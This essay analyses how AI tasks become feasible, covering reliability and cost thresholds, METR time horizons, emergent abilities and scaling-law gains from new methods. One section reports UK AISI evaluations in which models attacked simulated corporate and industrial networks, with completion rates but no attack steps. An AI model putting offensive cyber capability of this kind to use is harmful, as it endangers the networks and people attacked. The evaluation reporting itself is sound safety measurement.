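# Feasibility Thresholds in AI Progress: Changes of Method and Changes of Scale

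## What it means for a task to become feasible

In AI progress, a feasibility threshold is the point at which a task that was impossible or not worth attempting becomes doable at an acceptable cost and reliability. A proportional speedup, by contrast, makes an already feasible task faster or cheaper by some factor. The difference matters to forecasters because they disagree about whether AI will change the economy gradually or in jumps, and part of that disagreement is about which kind of improvement produces the jumps.

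Suppose a small firm pays $1,000 a month for an AI system that reads supplier invoices and enters them in its ledger. If a new version does the same work for $100, the firm saves $900 a month, and it could never save more than $1,000 a month on that volume of invoices. Suppose instead that the new version costs the same as the old one but can also close the books at year end, which means tracing missing payments, querying odd entries and producing accounts that an auditor will accept. The old version couldn't do this, so the firm paid a person to do it. The firm's gain now depends on what it paid that person, and isn't limited by what it was paying for the AI system.

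In this example, the price cut may itself make the task feasible for some buyers, such as a corner shop that would never have paid $1,000 but would pay $100. Whether a task is feasible therefore depends on the buyer's budget and the reliability required.

### Three ways for a task to be infeasible

When people say a system can't do a task, they may mean that it is too unreliable to use, too expensive at present budgets, or based on a method that cannot do the task at any budget.

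Unreliability is the most familiar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts of evidence published before December 2025, gives figures for software work. The best systems at the time had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person just over two hours, and an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Both lengths have grown since, but the gap between them shows that whether the two-hour task was feasible depended on how reliable the user needed the system to be. A programmer who can run tests and throw away the failures may accept a 50% success rate, but a payroll department won't. The report adds that even 80% probably falls short of what many professions would require before letting a system work alone.

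A task is too expensive when a known method would do it at a price that nobody will pay yet. When answers are easy to check, paying for repeated attempts can make up for an unreliable method. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and failures are independent, five attempts yield at least one success about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97), for five times the price plus the cost of checking. The expense can also be in building the system, which the developer pays for. The same review puts the largest development runs at roughly $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. The computing power in such runs has grown about fivefold a year, which allows a rough estimate of when a task will become feasible. On that trend, a task that needs 25 times the computing power of today's largest run is about two years away, provided investors keep paying.

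A task that is impossible for a method has no date at which it becomes feasible by that method. The clearest cases are those where the method lacks information or an operation that the task requires. For example, a language model whose training data ended last year, with no search tool and no information about a bookkeeping firm in its context, cannot report what a supplier charged the firm last week. A model a thousand times larger couldn't either, but even the small model could do the task easily if given the invoice file. "Impossible" here always means impossible for a particular method, and the same task may be trivial with a different method.

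All of these obstacles can produce the same failing score on a test. Failing scores are also weak evidence of impossibility because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, performance depends heavily on the particular test examples and on how the tester words the request. The report's list of things that most experts agreed AI could not do in late 2025 includes producing text free of false statements, household robotics, and mathematics that needs novel insight. Avoiding false statements is a matter of reliability. For the mathematics, the list doesn't specify whether the systems needed a higher success rate, more computing power or a different method, and each answer implies a different forecast.

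One check is to spend more and see whether the score improves. If it does, the obstacle was at least partly cost or reliability. If it does not, the method may be incapable of the task, or the task may need a far larger budget. A claim of impossibility therefore needs more than a score that does not improve. It also needs an argument about how the method works, such as the one about the missing invoice file.

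### How developers build, run and measure a model

"Budget" and "method" have carried a lot of weight so far, and making them exact takes some machine-learning vocabulary.

Current general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are set by numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples to improve the network's outputs. Inference is running the finished model on an input to compute an output. The developer paid for training, and the bookkeeping firm pays for inference. Both use computing resources, or compute, which researchers count in floating point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score.

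A scaling law is an observed regular relationship between the resources that go into a model (compute, data, number of weights) and its performance. It describes how performance changes with scale, when more resources are put through the same method. A method change alters the network's design, the training procedure or the way the model is run, at equal compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, yet it scores higher on several benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions, so more training compute cannot explain the improvement.

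Researchers can often express a method change as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra compute that the old method would need to match the new one. The review cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Those gains are proportional, but the review adds that algorithmic advances "can also enable qualitatively new capabilities", which may not be measurable this way. If the old method cannot do the task with any amount of compute, there is no finite factor to report.

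Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. When a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on code, the reward needs no human judge, and researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

After release, a model's weights normally don't change in response to what users type, but the model can still adapt to material in its input. If the input includes twenty invoices labeled with a firm's own account codes, the model may code the twenty-first correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input.

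Two further terms, online learning and continual learning, are easily confused. Online learning means learning from data as it arrives, often data that the learner's own actions produce. *CLaaS* (2026), a proposal for training language models on feedback from their use, defines it as fitting a task from a stream of observations "sampled once". Continual learning means acquiring lasting new skills without losing old ones; *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it in nearly those terms. A system can do either without the other. A network that updates its weights after every invoice learns online, but the updates may wipe out older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Conversely, developers already add knowledge to released models through occasional further training on prepared data, without a live stream.

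*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines continual learning even more broadly, as increasing competence while the world changes. It compares eight methods by that standard, including online reinforcement learning and methods that work on the prompt. Under this definition, changing the weights is only one way to achieve continual learning.

People debating AI timelines in public often use the two terms interchangeably, including in the much-discussed forecast that models able to learn on the job would suddenly become much more valuable. Such models would have to retain what they learn from a live stream of data, so a system that picks up a firm's habits on Monday and loses them by Friday would not qualify.

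### Jumps in inputs, capability and impact

"Sudden" needs the same care, because one quantity can change abruptly while another changes smoothly. Inputs are the money, compute, data and researchers' time that developers put in. Capability is what the resulting system can do, and impact is its effect on the world, such as on revenue or jobs. The essay *takes on takeoff* argues that smooth growth in compute or investment can produce a leap in something downstream, such as accuracy on a particular task.

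The same can happen between capability and impact. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives an example in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, where boats improve a little at a time until one can reach the next island. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches or surpasses people on almost all cognitive tasks.) Nuclear weapons show the reverse pattern. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that their leap in energy released per weight of explosive equaled about 7,000 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though it considers the evidence for this weak.

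AI Impacts argues that impact might stay smooth even when capability leaps, using guns as an example. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second were a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to produce it. The speed of guns would jump, but value for money would hardly change because the better gun would also have a far higher price. AI Impacts presents this as theory and isn't sure how well the record supports it. The argument also assumes that manufacturers can see the threshold and know what to spend on, which seems more plausible for a bigger version of a known design than for a method nobody has thought of.

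To size a jump, AI Impacts converts it into years. A discontinuity is progress well above what the past trend would predict, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals, minus the years that actually went by:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, until a new invention took it to 800. The 200 extra units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. The group counts jumps of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred or more as large. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a leap back to the old trend line after a century of stagnation scores zero. The past rate depends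 partly on judgement, since a researcher must decide whether the earlier points form a straight line or an exponential curve, and from what date. The group therefore labels a jump "robust" only where a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

The measure does not cover cases where a task first becomes feasible. It requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend, and a task that no system could do has a history of zeros. Any rise from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts sets such cases aside. It gives the example of a brand of scooter, where the number in the world rises from zero to one on the first day of production, which is not an impressive change.

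The remedy is to look at a broader measure that already has a history. "Year-end accounts closed by AI" starts from zero, but "cost of closing a set of accounts, by any means" goes back as far as the records do. AI Impacts argues that if a new ability mattered, it would show up in some such measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. If no broader measure changes, AI did cross the threshold, but crossing it had little effect.

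### The claim in two parts

The case for expecting sudden effects from new AI methods rests on two claims. The first is that large sudden effects come more from tasks becoming feasible than from proportional speedups. The second is that tasks become feasible more because of new methods than because of added compute.

Whether crossing a threshold changes much is a separate question from whether a new method caused the crossing. Steady growth in compute might take models past one threshold after another without any new method, with a burst of new uses each time. Or new methods might account for nearly every crossing, but the crossings might change little. For example, an AI might close a firm's accounts in an hour while the firm still waits three weeks for the auditor.

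According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, whereas increasing model size had not brought gradual improvement. This favours the claim about methods, since the change was in how people ran the model. It does not support the claim about crossings, because calculators had been adding large numbers for decades and no broad measure of machine arithmetic would have changed.

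*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, argues that practical ability may depend on many components that all have to be good enough at once. An AI system that lags in long-term memory, for example, could make an important jump once its memory is good enough. This would explain why crossing a threshold could have a large effect, but not whether the improvement would come from a new kind of memory or the existing kind at greater scale. AI Impacts, whose historical search identified ten events that caused large and robust discontinuities, finds none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing, though it considers the question open.

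To test the claim about crossings, someone has to fix the task, the budget and the required reliability beforehand, and then see whether the effect appears when the threshold is crossed or just grows as the price falls. Otherwise the claim could never fail, because when a price cut brings in a million customers, one can always say that each of them crossed a private threshold, as the corner shop did.

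To test the claim about methods, we can instead run the old and new methods at equal compute, then keep giving the old one more. If the old method catches up at ten times the compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year, then the new method made the task feasible about a year and a half earlier than scale alone would have. If the old method's results level off well short of what the task requires, and the way the method works explains why, then waiting for bigger computers would not have helped.

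## How gradual improvement makes a task feasible at one point in time

A task can become feasible on a particular date without any abrupt change in AI around that date. Prices fall a little each month, error rates fall a little with each new model, and at some point giving the task to AI becomes worthwhile. We should know how suddenly steady improvement alone can make a task feasible before we credit a new method with the change.

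### What a finished task costs

Take the small firm that wants an AI system to close its books at year end. Suppose an accountant would charge $2,000 for the job. One attempt by the AI system costs $20 to run and $180 to check, because a person has to read through the result. If V is the value of a finished set of accounts, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, c the cost of running it and k the cost of checking it, then an attempt is worth making when

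s × V > c + k

The firm can always hire the accountant, so a finished set from the AI system is worth at most $2,000 to it. The success rate must therefore exceed 10% ($200 ÷ $2,000). A firm that keeps trying until an attempt passes pays (c + k) ÷ s on average, which is below $2,000 only when s exceeds the same 10%.

This assumes that the check catches every failure. If a wrong set of accounts can pass the check and lead to a $50,000 fine, the firm has to add the expected fine to its costs and may need a success rate close to 100%.

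METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has looked for this kind of break-even point in real research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so they weren't worth paying for at any budget. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. Between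 those releases, agents improved enough to become cheaper than people for small gains on this task.

### Long chains of steps

Much of the work that firms would like to hand over has many steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure spoils the result, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. For a set of accounts that takes 100 steps, at $200 per attempt, this gives:

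| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing all 100 | Average cost of a finished set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | $33,800 |
| 0.99 | 37% | $546 |
| 0.999 | 90% | $221 |

The firm's break-even point of 10% corresponds to a success rate of about 0.977 per step. At 0.97, a finished set costs about $4,200, and at 0.98, about $1,500. A tester who scored single steps might not think this increase of one percentage point worth reporting, but it would lead the firm to stop hiring the accountant.

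Cheaper computing does little for this firm while a person has to check every attempt. With a 0.95 chance of success at each step, the firm would still pay about $30,000 for checking even if the system cost nothing to run. If software could check the accounts for free, a finished set would cost about $3,400. Halving the price of a run would then lower that to $1,700, so an ordinary price cut would make the task feasible.

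Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose checking is free, and each step costs c with the AI system and h with a person. A finished n-step task then costs n × c ÷ pⁿ with the AI system and n × h with the person, so the AI system is cheaper for tasks shorter than

n = ln(h ÷ c) ÷ (−ln p)

If a person costs 100 times as much per step as the AI system and p is 0.99, the limit is 458 steps. Making the system ten times cheaper raises the limit to 687, while making errors ten times rarer raises it to about 4,600. This fits the view that proportional speedups open up less new work than other improvements do, but errors can become rarer just as gradually as prices fall.

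The formula also assumes that the firm learns only at the end whether the work is right. If it can check each step and repeat the ones that fail, 100 steps with a 0.95 chance of success each take about 105 tries. Without those checks, it would need 169 complete attempts on average to get one with every step right. Work that a firm can check step by step becomes feasible much earlier and less suddenly.

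### A simulated network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test that resembles such a chain. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, from the developer Anthropic, completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

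If every step has the same probability p of success and an attempt ends at the first failure, the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². An average of 16 implies that p is about 0.95 and that about one attempt in five completes all 32 steps. Opus 4.6 had ten attempts at the largest budget, so it should have finished about twice. But it never finished; Mythos Preview was the first model to do so.

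Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a one-in-five chance of finishing would fail all ten about 11% of the time. But Mythos Preview also finished less often than the formula predicts. Its average of 22 steps implies that it would finish about 46% of attempts, and it finished 30%. If all steps were equally hard, the two models together would finish nearly 7 of 20 attempts on average. They finished 3, and the chance of a result that low would be about 5%. Some of the later steps are probably harder than the rest, which would explain the shortfall. In the extreme case, a model that always passes the first 16 steps and never passes the seventeenth also averages 16 steps and finishes no attempts. Improving that model's performance on one step could take it from no completions to many, a sharper jump than the chain formula allows.

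The real test is easier than the formula implies, because an agent can retry a failed step until its budget runs out. AISI measured the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and allowed up to 100 million per attempt. Within the range AISI tested, models kept getting further as the budget grew, so added compute improved results without any change to the model.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved after further development) finished 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference. The later checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. The earlier version had got stuck in that test's ordinary office-network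 sections and never completed the industrial part, which the test was meant to assess. That, too, suggests that particular hard steps matter more than an average error rate.

AISI's results show how much the choice of score matters. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of steps completed rose by about a third, while the share of attempts that finished the task went from none to three in ten. The results do not separate the effect of scale from that of new methods, because Anthropic may have changed both.

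### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, applies the same reasoning to tasks of every length. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times people doing the tasks, runs the model several times on each one, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Users who need greater reliability can use the 80% point instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

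The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a chain of steps would explain the shape of these curves. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), which the research group Forethought published, he supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

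success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon should therefore be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it, and the 99.9% horizon about one seven-hundredth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considers this close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

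Ord calculates that, with the horizon doubling every seven months, a task that AI can do with 50% reliability reaches 80% about a year later and 99% about four years later. The failure rate falls steadily, but the task becomes feasible at different times for users who need different levels of reliability.

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted this model badly. On METR's original set of tasks its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that every model fails less often per minute as a task proceeds. Hamilton's formula adds an exponent k:

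success rate = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

When k is 1, the rate is constant. The AI models' k values cluster around 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is closer to 27 minutes but still well above it. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k, but the estimate was ordinary. He says he is "pretty puzzled"; noise in the data may explain the result.

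The exponent matters most to users who need high reliability. For a model with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, and a k of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain, although much useful work needs 99% reliability. Nobody can predict from these data when such work will become feasible.

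Treating a success rate as the chance of success on every task also ignores differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed third. If the model succeeds half the time on those, five attempts raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 66%, compared with 97% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success. For the third that it always fails, the user needs a better model or a different method.

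### How far the horizons have come

As models improved, METR was left with few tasks long enough to tell the strong ones apart. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

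AISI ran into the same limit with a separate set of short cyber tasks. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well above that trend, but AISI couldn't tell how far above because both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. It could measure a horizon only by capping the models at 2.5 million tokens per task.

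METR released a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

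Horizons are shorter still on the work that companies do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Success declined less with length than it would if agents failed at a constant rate per hour. In that case, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones. However, the two groups of tasks may differ in more than length.

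In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that it times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Naam's point holds if a reader takes "a work week" to mean a week of an employee's job. A firm deciding which tasks to give to AI would learn more by collecting figures like OpenAI's on its own work.

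The horizon trend provides little evidence about the relative effects of scale and method, because developers introduced new training methods and much larger training runs over the same years, and METR measured the combined effect. That effect was fairly gradual, even as the list of tasks that models could finish kept growing.

### Jumps that appear as models grow

Some researchers believe that scale alone can produce sudden new abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues brought the term *emergent abilities* into the debate to describe abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly above a certain size or amount of compute. Their examples included multi-step reasoning, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Smaller models did no better than chance, but performance rose well above chance beyond some scale.

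Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to copy an eight-digit account number, and the tester gives credit only if every digit is right. By the chain formula, as accuracy per digit rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct numbers rises from 2% to 17% to 66%. A tester who recorded the probability of each correct digit would see steady improvement. Schaeffer's group rescored published results with continuous measures and found that most of the jumps disappeared, though they allowed that some might be real.

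Later experiments found jumps even under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On two multiple-choice exams, both performance and the probability that a model gave to the correct answer began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found several continuous measures changing abruptly together. Those measures included word length and vocabulary, so the result is better evidence of a sudden change in the model than of a new useful ability.

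Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a jump in performance between two sizes might be due to chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small models to add numbers, with hundreds of runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the model's largest error on any single digit.

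As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs rose gradually. Models with a single layer failed however wide they were. No run succeeded below a minimum size, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer who trained one model per size could therefore see a jump and place the threshold much too high.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at what changes inside the model. It used language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of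 the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier word counts when the model computes the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, and the earlier checkpoint could then do most of what the later one could. In a separate puzzle, they knew the correct pattern in advance, and when they nudged the model towards it, learning became smooth and almost immediate. Greater size, a lucky random seed or a change in training can therefore each move a model past the same threshold.

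The experiments show that some jumps remain even with continuous scoring. But all these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody can afford to repeat the largest training runs hundreds of times, so it is still unknown how often the largest models acquire skills this way.

### When a jump in the score is a jump in usefulness

A firm can benefit from a sudden rise in a model's score even when the model has improved smoothly. If the model copies account numbers for payments, one wrong digit stops a payment from arriving, so the firm cares about the share of numbers that are fully correct, and that share does rise suddenly. Scoring each digit would show the gradual improvement behind the rise, but the rise would be just as useful. If the model were translating a supplier's letter instead, the firm could tolerate an occasional odd word. Giving credit only for perfect translations would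 then show a jump that readers didn't notice. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric has to be interpreted in relation to actual mastery of the task.

Conversely, an abrupt change inside a model may have no value to a buyer. Zhao and colleagues also retrained parts of existing language models on text that included some multiple-choice questions. With few such questions, one group of runs scored near 0% because the models didn't answer in the required format. Another group had learned the format and scored 25% or more, where guessing gives 25%. The two groups remained distinct under continuous scoring, so the jump was real, but a model that goes from 0% to 25% has learned the answer format and still does no better than guessing.

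The test also has to resemble the conditions in which the system will be used. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but that it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Going from no completions to three in ten on "The Last Ones" is therefore evidence of a jump in usefulness only for attacks on weakly defended networks.

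When a buyer values only complete success, the completion rate gives very little warning that a task is about to become feasible. On a 100-step task, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% increases the chance of finishing from 0.003% to 0.6%, but a test with ten attempts would almost certainly show no successes at either level. A test of the individual steps would show that the error rate had halved.

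## New methods that change how performance grows with compute

Time horizons and cyber tests measure the combined effect of bigger training runs and better methods. To separate the two, researchers estimate how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. This factor, the compute-equivalent gain, may be the same at every scale or may grow as training runs get bigger. This determines how much longer, without the new method, users would have waited for AI that could do a given task.

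### Constant gains and growing gains

Suppose a developer finds a technique that halves the compute needed to train a model to any given standard, whether the model is small or huge. On a graph of error against compute with logarithmic axes, the technique shifts the line to the left without changing its slope.

Other methods tilt the line. A language model's loss tends to fall as a power of training compute, down to a floor that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. The part above the floor is the reducible error. If E is the reducible error and C the training compute, then

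E = A × C^(−α)

where A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent, which determines how quickly error falls. Take an old method with an exponent of 0.05 and a new one with 0.06, and choose units in which both have an error of 1 at C = 1. To match what the new method achieves with compute C, the old method needs C^1.2, because (C^1.2)^(−0.05) = C^(−0.06). The gain is C^1.2 ÷ C, or C^0.2.

| Compute | Old method's error | New method's error | Gain |
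|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.56 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.32 | 0.25 | 100 |

The errors in each row are fairly close, but the gains are large because both methods improve so slowly with compute. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute (2^20) with an exponent of 0.05, and about 100,000 times with an exponent of 0.06.

Real exponents can be more favorable than these. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving the reducible error takes roughly 90 times the compute under Chinchilla, a widely used scaling law from 2022. They also connect this error to a model's failure rate on tasks where it has to get a string of words right. If its chance of a mistake is small and independent at each word, the failure rate is roughly proportional to the reducible error, so halving the failure rate also takes roughly 90 times the compute.

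In the table, a developer who never used more than 10⁵ units of compute would have got a tenfold gain from the new method. The second factor of ten appears only at 10¹⁰ units. Crediting that factor to the method alone or to the compute alone would be arbitrary, because it requires both.

### Turning a gain into years

If the largest training runs grow by a factor g each year, the old method catches up after

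years saved = log(gain) ÷ log(g)

If compute grows fivefold a year, a 100-fold gain in efficiency makes a task feasible about 2.9 years sooner, and a doubling about five months sooner. With any finite gain, the old method would eventually do the task too, unless its error levelled off above what the task allows, as researchers have proved for some methods on some problems.

A better exponent saves more years the further off a task is, whereas a constant-factor gain saves the same number of years on every task. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well today, their exponents are 0.05 and 0.06, and compute grows by the same factor each year. Where the new method needs C times today's compute, the old one needs C^1.2 times, so the old method takes 1.2 times as long to reach each milestone. The new method would therefore reach one task in five years instead of six, and a more distant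 one in twenty years instead of twenty-four.

The conversion assumes that compute keeps growing. If growth slows to a doubling each year, the same 100-fold gain is worth 6.6 years, and if growth stops, the old method never catches up. Growth could stop for lack of money, since scaling up a $500 million training run a hundredfold would cost $50 billion at constant prices. It could also stop for lack of data. The Chinchilla rule increases model size and training text in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much text, and developers can't increase the supply of internet text tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) adds energy constraints, chip supply and regulation. Under any of these limits, the old method may never do a task that it could do in principle.

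The old method also has to be able to use the extra compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that improvements in model design since 2019 have mattered most in making this possible. As models grew, training runs became unstable or very slow, or ran out of memory, and much of the research went into fixing those problems. Gundlach and colleagues had a smaller problem of this kind when they trained transformers with an older optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. They found it almost impossible to scale up once each update used more than 128 examples. A training run that uses the old method with a hundred times the compute may therefore be impossible to complete.

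### From LSTMs to transformers

Before transformers, many of the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Transformers, introduced in 2017, can draw directly on all the earlier words when processing each new one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, with many later refinements. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress came from the switch to transformers and how much from the refinements.

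They began with ablations, removing or reverting one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. On a transformer with 3.6 million weights, most refinements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the rule by which each unit responds to its input) by 1.17. Moving the step that keeps signals in a steady range from after each layer's main computation to before it gave a factor of 1.87, and simplifying that step gave 1.09. Different schedules for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

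The refinements were worth even less together. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of them predicts a gain of 3.55, but the team measured a combined gain of only 1.33 when it reverted all four at once. A modern transformer beat the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, compared with a predicted 21.7. Old parts may work worse in a modern model than in the models they were designed for. If so, testing one part at a time exaggerates the value of each newer part.

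These factors are tiny beside the existing estimate of total progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, implied that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each:

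| Model | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

Switching from LSTMs to transformers changed the scaling exponent a lot more than later refinements, which barely affected it. Within the experiments, the transformer's compute advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating the fitted lines to the training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold, which equals 2.7 years of compute growth at fivefold per year. Every further tenfold increase in compute more than doubles the gain.

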